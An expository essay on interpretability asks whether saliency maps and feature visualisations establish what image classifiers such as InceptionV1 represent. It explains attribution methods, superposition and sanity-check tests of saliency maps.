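# Do saliency maps and feature visualisations show what neural networks represent?

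## What does it mean to say that part of a network represents something?

Saliency maps and feature visualisations are pictures that researchers use to study neural networks, especially networks that process images. A saliency map is a heat map laid over one input image. It marks the pixels or regions that some scoring method rates as most important to the network's output. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that a computer adjusts step by step to activate one chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. Both belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

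People often treat saliency maps and feature visualisations as evidence of what a network represents. If a saliency map highlights a dog's face, they may conclude that the network recognised the face. If a feature visualisation is full of snouts and ears, they may conclude that some part of the network represents dog heads. Whether the pictures support these conclusions depends on what "represents" means, and researchers use the word in different senses, some much stronger than others.

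### Inside an image classifier

Much of the work on these pictures concerns one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Google researchers trained it to classify images using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each of 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds.

Between input and output lies a stack of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit computes a single number, its activation. It multiplies the activations of units in the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. For unit j, with b as a constant offset:

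a_j = max(0, w_1j·a_1 + w_2j·a_2 + … + b_j)

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that all units in InceptionV1 have this form. Activity in an earlier unit excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, which produces a grid of activations called a channel. Researchers usually treat a channel as one unit.

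The last layer produces the class scores, or logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all classes, where z_k is the score for class k. The probability of "beagle" can therefore rise because the score for "beagle" went up or because the scores for other classes went down.

A gradient measures how much one number would change if each of many other numbers changed very slightly. During training, a computer calculates how the network's error depends on each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the same method can be applied to the input. With the weights fixed, the gradient of the "beagle" score with respect to the pixels measures how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. Many saliency maps start from this gradient. Feature visualisation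 uses the gradient of a unit's activation to change the image in ways that increase the activation.

### Structural and semantic claims

The claim that a unit receives strong positive weights from three units in the previous layer is structural. It concerns the network's parts and their connections, and anyone who has the network's file can check it by reading three numbers. "This unit represents dog heads" is a semantic claim because it links the unit to something outside the network, and the file has no entry for dogs.

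In practice the two are mixed. When Olah and colleagues trace a dog-head unit back to units for left-facing and right-facing heads, their account of the wiring uses labels that somebody had to establish by other means.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, divide research on the internals of networks along a similar line. They define semantic interpretation as the study of which latent properties a network learns and represents, and how these contribute to its behaviour. Algorithmic interpretation is the study of which operations the network performs over its representations. An algorithmic account in this sense is more than a structural claim, because it describes operations on representations and so needs semantic claims to specify what the operations are about.

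### Information, use and function

The weakest semantic claim is an information claim, which means that knowing the unit's activation tells you something about whether a property is present in the input. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) call this the least restrictive concept of representation. It requires only that an internal state depend statistically on some feature of the world. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement.

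A precise test for information claims comes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Let h be the activations of some part of a network across a set of inputs, and Z the property in question. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) measures the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Researchers estimate it with a probe, a separate small classifier that they train to predict Z from h. The probe's average error on inputs outside its training set puts a ceiling on the remaining uncertainty, and so a floor under the information. A successful probe therefore establishes an information claim.

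A use claim adds that the network's outputs depend on that information. Probes cannot show this because, as Davies and Khakzar note, they measure what someone can predict from the activations, but not whether the network uses that information. Harding's test for use is to intervene on the activations so that no plausible probe can predict the property from them as confidently as before, while leaving everything else unchanged, and see whether the network does its task worse.

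The condition about leaving everything else unchanged is hard to meet, because the same activations carry information about many properties. In Harding's example, a language model has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in a sentence about a man with several children. Its activations may carry information about both the number of each noun and the sentence's grammatical structure. If an intervention meant to remove information about number also damages information about structure, we can't tell from a wrong verb which of the two the model was using.

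The strongest claim is that the unit's function is to stand for the property, so the unit can be wrong. Harding counts a representation as incorrect when it leads the rest of the system to process an input as though the input had a property it lacks. She imagines that the language model BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state means "verb" even when the word is a noun.

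If representation were only correlation, a representation could never be wrong. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Suppose that certain electrical outlets evoke the same response. If the region represents whatever its activity correlates with, it represents "face or outlet", and its response to an outlet is correct. That response is a mistake only if the region's function is to pick out faces.

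A unit in InceptionV1 illustrates how one of these claims can be true while another is false. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a unit in one of the middle layers whose first synthetic image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. More varied synthetic images and real photographs suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

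In a photo collection where most of the fur belongs to dogs, the activation of such a unit is likely to be a fair guide to whether a dog's head is in the picture. If an engineer set every weight leading out of the unit to zero, the activation would be as good a guide as before and a probe would score the same, but nothing later in the network would depend on it. The information claim would still be true even though the use claim was false. This happens in real systems too. Baker and colleagues cite evidence from neuroscience that some information researchers can decode from a system has no causal effect in it.

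Now suppose that the weights are restored, that a high activation raises the scores for dog breeds, and that removing the unit's information about dog heads makes the network worse at recognising dogs. The use claim then holds as well, but it doesn't settle whether the unit's response to the spoon is a mistake. If the unit's function is to stand for dog heads, the response is a false alarm. If its function is to stand for a furry texture, the response is much closer to correct, and any mistake lies in later layers that treat the texture as evidence of a dog. The results of the intervention fit both descriptions. Olah and colleagues remark that people in the field lack clear language for this difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector".

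Philosophers disagree about what makes a state represent one thing rather than another, such as cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as the search for a theory of content. The candidates include the state's relation to inputs, to outputs, to the training examples and to other representations. For InceptionV1, the training history is of limited help. Training favoured correct category labels and never dog heads as such, so researchers have to infer an inner unit's job from what it contributes to the labels. In biology, scientists have known for decades that moving dark spots excite a region of the frog's brain and that this region sets off the strike at prey, but according to Baker and colleagues, they still debate what exactly the frog's brain represents.

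Researchers also disagree about whether the possibility of error belongs in the definition of representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes it and applies it to a small network that judges whether items are the same. When an internal part takes the value for "same" on two inputs that differ, it is natural to call this a misrepresentation, and the misrepresentation helps explain the wrong output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves error out of its criteria, on the ground that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. That argument concerns which states qualify as representations. It is less helpful for deciding whether to label a unit "dog head", since using the label commits one to a view on whether the unit's response to the spoon is an error.

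### Vehicles, contents and the word "feature"

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, which is whatever carries it, from its content, which is what it is about. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be a unit's activation and the content might be dog heads.

Williams and colleagues recommend this distinction to interpretability researchers because the field uses "feature" both for parts of the network (vehicles) and for properties of the input (contents). Iwan Williams's post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. Olah and colleagues write that features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles, but elsewhere they mention neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are contents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022)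 mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Yet their preferred working definition links the two senses by defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular.

Machine learning researchers often use "representation" loosely to mean any pattern of activations in the middle of a network, whether or not the pattern serves a function.

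Researchers can ask what a vision model represents (the content), such as dogs or merely fluffy things, and what in the network carries that information (the vehicle), such as one unit or a combination of units. These two questions need different evidence. Even a precise answer about the vehicle doesn't settle whether the model represents dogs or fluffy things.

### Polysemantic units

Many units respond to several unrelated things, although the examples so far have assumed that each unit has one content to find. Researchers call these units polysemantic. The best-known case is unit 55 in the InceptionV1 layer named mixed4e. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that it responded to cats, foxes and cars. In 2020 Olah and colleagues listed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. According to the later paper, the unit's synthetic images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car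 fronts as separate items, so the unit is not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

The label "cat" could pass an information test for such a unit, since a high activation does make a cat more likely, but it would be wrong whenever the unit responded to a car. The label "cat face, cat leg or car front" covers the known cases but has the same defect as "face or outlet". If we extend the list for each new stimulus that excites the unit, no response can ever count as an error. Polysemantic units also make the wiring harder to read. Olah and colleagues note that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

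Elhage and colleagues propose an explanation, the superposition hypothesis. A layer with n units can have only n mutually perpendicular directions of activity, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. If most properties are absent from most inputs, a network can store more properties than it has units by giving each its own direction, though the properties then interfere with each other slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

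If large networks do the same, the natural vehicle for a content is often a direction across many units, so examining a single unit is a poor way to find a single content. Sparse autoencoders are based on this idea and learn a large set of such directions from a network's activations.

Researchers still disagree about how far single units mislead. Elhage and colleagues thought it rare for a neuron in a large language model to match one clean property. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, likewise warn that mixtures of unrelated patterns can undermine explanations of single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have since found that descriptions of a language model's computation based on its ordinary neurons are as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoders, and they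 reject the view that neurons generally cannot be interpreted. Their result weakens the case for abandoning neurons as vehicles of representation. But sparsity is a structural property, and identifying the few neurons involved in a behaviour does not by itself show what any of them represents.

### The claims attached to the pictures

A saliency map concerns one output for one input. Davies and Khakzar group such maps with explanations of behaviour and compare them to behaviourist psychology, which related stimulus to response without mentioning inner states. Taken literally, a saliency map involves no claim about what any unit represents, but its readers usually want more. Someone who sees a dog's face highlighted and concludes that the network recognised the dog by its face is making a use claim, which is that the network had information about the face and its answer depended on that information.

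Feature visualisations have been used to make stronger claims about representation. Davies and Khakzar count them as semantic interpretation at the level of the single neuron, in which a researcher finds or generates the inputs that excite a neuron most and looks for what they have in common. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced the work by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, said that the images show what every neuron in the network "detects", from edges and textures up to parts of objects. The following year, Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) described neurons in the middle layers as detectors for buttons, patches of cloth and buildings. Calling a neuron a detector gives it a function, which implies that it can make mistakes. A button detector that responds to a coin has made one, just as a smoke detector has when burnt toast sets it off.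 Yet the 2018 announcement conceded that the earlier work had not explained how these neurons connect to what the network does in practice, so Google had publicly claimed a function for them before it had evidence of how the network used them.

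## How is a saliency map computed, and what does it say?

A saliency map displays one number for each pixel of the input image. This number, called an attribution, is meant to measure how much the pixel contributed to a chosen output, such as the score for "beagle". Methods define contribution differently, so two of them can give the same pixel very different attributions even when both are computed correctly.

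Let x be the input image, x_i the value of pixel i, and f(x) the network's output, a single number. The gradient of f has one component per pixel, which is the slope ∂f/∂x_i.

### The gradient and two variants

Gradient maps for deep image classifiers go back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but in the immediate neighbourhood of any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the components of the gradient. The map is therefore

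saliency_i = |∂f/∂x_i|

For colour images, the map uses the largest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, which shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most.

These maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to make n copies of the image, add random noise to each, and average the gradients:

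SmoothGrad_i(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i, evaluated at x + noise_k

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Averaging slightly changes what the map measures, which is now how sensitive the score is on average across noisy versions of the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of f. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye because they had no correct answers to compare them with. They also acknowledged that the scattered pixels in the original maps might accurately reflect how the network decides.

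Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass itself. A gradient travels from the output back to the pixels, layer by layer. On the way it meets the operation that replaces negative totals with zero, which researchers call a ReLU. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU whose input was positive and stops at one whose input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also stops the signal wherever the signal arriving from above is negative:

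signal below = signal above, if the ReLU's input and the signal above are both positive; otherwise 0

The result is a sharp picture of the pixels that increase the output through paths with no inhibitory signal at any ReLU. It is unclear what quantity the picture measures. Springenberg and colleagues themselves note that such methods "do not compute a true gradient but rather an imputed version". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that the pictures barely change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

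### Integrated Gradients

A slope at one point can be a poor guide to how much an input has contributed overall. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The output equals x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. The curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, even though changing x alone from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

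One early remedy was to multiply the gradient by the input:

(gradient × input)_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

In a linear model, this product is exactly what pixel i adds to the score. In a nonlinear model, it still depends on the slope at a single point, and here it is 2 × 0 = 0.

Integrated Gradients uses slopes from many points. It needs a baseline x', an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and it follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

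IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the change in pixel i from baseline to input. With input 2 and baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the change is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1.

Both answers are correct because the two methods measure different things. The gradient measures how much the output would change if x moved slightly from 2, and it wouldn't change. Integrated Gradients measures how much of the difference between f(2) and f(0) x accounts for, and x accounts for all of it. Similarly, adding a litre to a bath filled to the overflow pipe won't raise the level, although the water already in the bath is why the level is high.

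With several inputs, the attributions add up to the change in output:

IG_1 + IG_2 + … = f(x) − f(x')

This property is called completeness. It holds because, at each point on the line, the output's rate of change is the sum over pixels of slope times distance, and adding up those rates from start to finish gives the total change. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 points, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the attributions add up to the total change. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign. Unlike the values in a plain gradient map, an attribution of 0.3 means that the pixel contributed 0.3 to the change in score, and a negative attribution means that the pixel lowered the score.

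### What the baseline changes

In the example, moving the baseline changes the attribution even though the function and the input stay the same. A baseline of −1 gives an attribution of 2, and a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5. A baseline of 1 gives 0 because f(1) and f(2) are equal.

When there are several inputs, the baseline also affects how much credit each one gets. Sarpong and Commey use f = x_1·x_2 with both inputs equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. They regard both results as valid, but for different comparisons.

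For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, which contains no objects and usually gets a score near zero. The formula multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from black, so a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero. Smilkov and colleagues noticed the same effect in gradient × input. If a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will never highlight the ball. Other choices, which define differently what it means for something to be missing from a picture, include the average training image (a uniform grey for ImageNet), a blurred copy of the photograph, or an average over many real images.

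### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a group's earnings among its members in 1953, and researchers later applied it to the inputs of a model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called their version SHAP. Begin with no inputs known and reveal them one at a time in some order, recording how much each one moves the expected output. The attribution of input i is its average effect over all possible orders:

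φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The factorials give the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. SHAP is also complete, but its attributions add up to the difference between this output and the model's average output.

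Sundararajan and colleagues show that Shapley values can differ from their own method, Integrated Gradients. Let f be the smaller of x_1 and x_2, with inputs x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives x_1 all the credit because x_1 is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values average over both orders of changing the inputs from 0 to their actual values. The output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second input is changed, so each input gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

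Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three of these conditions: the attributions add up correctly, an absent input gets zero, and an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. But the theorem applies only after someone has defined v(S). They can fill in the missing inputs with values that are plausible given the known ones, or draw them independently. Sarpong and Commey note that these methods agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

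Calculating SHAP attributions exactly requires evaluating every subset of inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each added input. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, evaluates a sample of subsets and estimates the attributions by weighted linear regression. Treating each patch of neighbouring pixels as a single input, as the related method LIME does, reduces the number of inputs.

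### Grad-CAM

The methods so far score pixels. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, scores positions in the last convolutional layer. Let A^k_ij be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and Z the number of positions. The first step measures how strongly the class score depends on each channel, averaged over positions:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂f/∂A^k_ij

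The second adds up the channels' activation grids, weighted by these numbers, and discards negative totals:

map = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A^k )

The map shows where in the image the network's active channels, on balance, favour the class. Its grid is coarse, 14 by 14 for the networks in the original paper, so software enlarges it to cover the photograph.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether a box drawn around the brightest region of a map matched the box that people had drawn around the object. On ImageNet, the top guess was wrong 56.5 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 61.1 per cent with plain gradients. The test measures how well a map locates the object, which may not coincide with the evidence the network uses. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, the attributions for a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf it was sitting on.

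### Masks that keep the output

Other methods change the image and measure how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of the image with a moving patch to find which parts mattered for classification. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) replaced the patch with a learned mask, which assigns every pixel a number between 0 and 1. The method "deleted" a region by replacing it with a constant colour, adding noise or blurring it. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) looked for the smallest area that keeps the network's response above a chosen threshold.

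A recent member of this family is SEAMS, from Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?* It searches for a mask that minimises

average of ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖² + λ·α

where g is the output to preserve, x̃ is the altered image, and α is a budget that limits how much of the original the mask can keep. Wherever the mask removes a pixel, SEAMS fills the gap with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. The average runs over random crops, rotations and similar changes, so that the mask doesn't depend on one exact framing. A search of 2,000 steps takes about 40 seconds per image.

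Trędowicz and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from sufficiency. A small change to a pixel may strongly affect the output, yet a sufficient mask can leave that pixel out if the same information is available elsewhere in the image. In the one-input example, a mask can scale the input down from 2 to 1 before the output drops, so half the input is sufficient.

In one test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the 10 per cent of pixels that each method ranked highest and filled in the rest by interpolation. A vision transformer, a newer type of image network, then gave the target class an average probability of 74 per cent with SEAMS, 51 per cent with Integrated Gradients and 14 per cent with SmoothGrad. SEAMS should do well on this test because it optimises for nearly the same thing. More surprisingly, the masks for two networks with different architectures overlapped by less than 0.15 on the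 same images, where 1 would mean identical masks, while repeated runs on one network overlapped by 0.52 to 0.62. A region that is sufficient for one network may therefore do little to explain another. The masks also depend on the fill-in, and Trędowicz and colleagues describe them as sufficient only in combination with it.

### Matching the map to the question

The table shows what each method measures and the value it gives for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. Methods that need a baseline use 0.

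| Method | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much would a slight change to this pixel move the output? | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | How much would it do so on average, across noisy copies? | About 0.16 with noise of standard deviation 1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Which pixels excite the output by routes with no inhibitory signal? | 0 |
| Gradient × input | What would this pixel add if the slope here held all the way down to zero? | 0 |
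| Integrated Gradients | How much of the change from the baseline does this pixel account for, along a straight line? | 1 |
| Shapley values | How much does revealing this input move the output, averaged over all orders? | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | Where were channels active that favour this class? | Needs a convolutional layer |
| Sufficiency mask | How little of the input is enough to keep the output? | Half of it |

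Guided Backpropagation also gives 0, but for a different reason from the gradient. The ReLU enters this function with a minus sign, so the signal passed back to it is always negative, and Guided Backpropagation blocks negative signals. It therefore gives 0 even at an input of 0.5, where the slope is 1.

Two recent taxonomies sort saliency methods by the questions behind them. Sarpong and Commey classify the methods by what they assume: what the absence of an input means, what the input is compared with, which path connects the two, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity is passed back through the layers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement often comes from assumptions that users rarely see.

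Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, start from what the user wants to know. "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?" are different questions. Fur texture, for example, might help to distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat. Integrated Gradients can compare the two breeds if f is the husky score minus the shih-tzu score. Because the method is linear, the resulting map is the signed husky map minus the signed shih-tzu map, and evidence that raises both scores equally cancels out.

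Most of these methods are about a decade old, but researchers still use them. Elisha and colleagues name Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients as popular examples. Sarpong and Commey call Integrated Gradients the most widely used method of its family and Kernel SHAP the default for arbitrary models. In 2026, Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with older methods, including gradient × input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the 2019 extremal masks, and with newer methods designed for transformers.

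### A location and a weight, but no property

Suppose a map for "beagle" is bright over the dog's eye. Those pixels show an eye, but they also show a dark disc and an area of high contrast. The map has only one number for each position, which isn't enough to distinguish "eye" from "dark disc" or "high contrast".

A gradient depends only on how f behaves right next to the image, and Integrated Gradients only on how it behaves along one line. Suppose one network responds to eyes, another to dark discs and a third to contrast. If their scores agree for this photograph, for slight alterations of it and for the darkened versions between it and the baseline, their maps will be identical. A photograph of a coat with a black button would separate them, because only the second and third networks would respond to the button, but the maps don't show how the networks would respond to that photograph.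 Researchers have also proved impossibility theorems about attribution methods in general.

Shapley values and masks use a wider range of altered images, but they hide or reveal whole patches, and hiding the patch removes the eye, the disc and the contrast together. The sign of a gradient shows whether the score would rise if a pixel became darker. But a darker pupil is also a darker disc with more contrast, so all three descriptions predict the same sign.

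Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to locate a "tiger cat" in a photograph, but acknowledged that the coarse map left it unclear why the network had chosen that particular label. They then multiplied the map by Guided Backpropagation to get a sharper picture, and reported that it identified features such as stripes, pointy ears and eyes. The sharper picture gave finer locations, but the people looking at it supplied the names of the features. Sundararajan and colleagues were more reserved about their own method, stating in their conclusion that they had not addressed how input features interact or what logic the network employs.

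Saliency scores are easier to interpret when the inputs already have meanings, as words do. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. A high score on a word identifies something much more specific than a high score on a patch of pixels, but the score on "charles" doesn't show whether the network would treat other first names the same way.

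In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, Kumar (2025) infers what a network detects directly from where its saliency map is bright. Kumar trained small networks to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, including one with 24 hidden units that separated 4s from 9s. The saliency map was bright along the vertical stem and horizontal cross-bar for a correctly classified 4, and on the loop and stem for a 9. Kumar writes that this "confirms that the model has learned a semantically meaningful feature detector".

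The map is evidence that the score depended on the pixels in those places. Calling the network a cross-bar detector also implies that something inside it responds to cross-bars as such, but the map doesn't measure the response of any hidden unit. A network could produce a similar map by adding up the ink at a few fixed positions. Such a network would treat a blot in the right place like a cross-bar, and might miss a cross-bar drawn a few pixels lower.

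Kumar also examined a 4 that the network had mistaken for a 9. The map was dim on the cross-bar and bright on the upper stem and the empty space beside it. Kumar takes this as direct evidence that the network ignored the decisive feature. If the map shows gradients, the empty space may instead be bright because the loop of a 9 closes near the top, so adding ink there could well change the score.

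The paper includes an experiment that blanked out part of each image to compare the robustness of larger and smaller networks. The blank squares, 7 pixels on a side, were placed at random, so the results can't show whether the highlighted strokes mattered more than the rest of the digit. Even a square aimed at the cross-bar would have removed the stroke and the ink at those positions together, so it couldn't have distinguished between the two explanations.

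## Do saliency maps depend on what the network has learned?

Training changes a network's weights, so a claim that the network has learned to detect something, such as the cross-bar of a 4, is a claim about its weights. A saliency map that would look the same with random weights can't support such a claim. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this reasoning in 2018, and researchers were still using them in 2026.

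### The parameter test and the label test

The parameter test compares the map for a trained network with the map for a copy that has random weights. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers and recomputed the map, then repeated this for each lower layer in turn until no trained weights remained. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. The randomised copy is a null model, a comparison system that lacks the property claimed. Researchers have since tested sparse autoencoders with a similar comparison.

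The networks were Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1 that classifies ImageNet photographs, and two smaller networks, one of which was convolutional. The smaller networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and small pictures of clothes from Fashion MNIST.

In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained each network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Since these labels follow no rule, a network can only memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new images. If a method's maps for this network resemble its maps for a network trained on correct labels, they can't explain how images relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on the digits and clothes but not on ImageNet.

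They measured the similarity of two maps in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by attribution and measures how well the two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They calculated it both with the signs of the attributions and with absolute values. For ImageNet they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches, and a measure that compares the directions of edges in the two maps. Real maps scored close to zero against random noise on every measure.

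### What changed and what stayed the same

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomised, and Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Their maps did not change in the parameter test, however much of the network was randomised. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

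In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for a copy with completely random weights, so the maps gave information about the X-ray but not about what the network had learned.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were mixed. In maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. SSIM, the edge measure and the rank correlation of absolute values all stayed high. But the signs were scrambled, and the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A pixel that had counted in favour of "junco" could now just as easily count against it, and a viewer who saw only the map's brightness would not notice.

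Even Grad-CAM's result depends on the similarity measure. Measured by SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, using no network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found them strikingly similar, especially for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. The edges tended to fall on parts of the object that a person would expect to matter. A viewer who expects the network to use a bird's beak will find the beak outlined in either picture, and may take the outline as confirmation.

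To see how edges get into the maps, they analysed a very small network. It slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the rest. For a pixel away from the border, the gradient is

∂f/∂x = Σ a_k·w_k

where the sum runs over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel, w_k is the weight that falls on the pixel at position k, and a_k is 1 if the filter's result there is positive and 0 if not. In a uniform patch of sky the filter gives the same result everywhere, so all nine a_k are equal and every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some a_k are 1 and others 0, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. The edge shows up for almost any choice of weights, including random ones. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

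### Why the outline survives random weights

Gradient × input keeps the outline for a simpler reason. For example, an image might have three pixels, (0, 0, 1), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the trained and random networks might have the gradients below.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient × input, trained network | 0 | 0 | 3 |
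| Gradient, random network | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Gradient × input, random network | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The two gradients are unrelated, but both products are zero on the black pixels because zero times any slope is zero. A program that draws absolute values and scales the largest to full brightness will therefore produce the same picture for both, with two dark pixels and one bright one. The rank correlation between the absolute values is 1. With signs included it is −1, but it would have been +1 if the random slope at the third pixel had been positive, so the signed correlation averages about zero over many random networks. The same holds for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

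Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, made this point against an early version of the study. They observed that nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in the same places. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the original map and the randomised one fell to about 0.4, close to the 0.42 they measured after multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers. With the signs restored, the original correlation fell to zero.

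Their reply shows that the attributions do depend on the weights, but that the usual way of drawing them hides this. The attributions sum to the change in score, and this sum shrank towards zero as the network lost its learned weights. Rescaling each map to full brightness removes that information. Adebayo and colleagues answered that viewers can't see such a total anyway. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that maps need more careful drawing, and said they had not shown these methods to be trustworthy.

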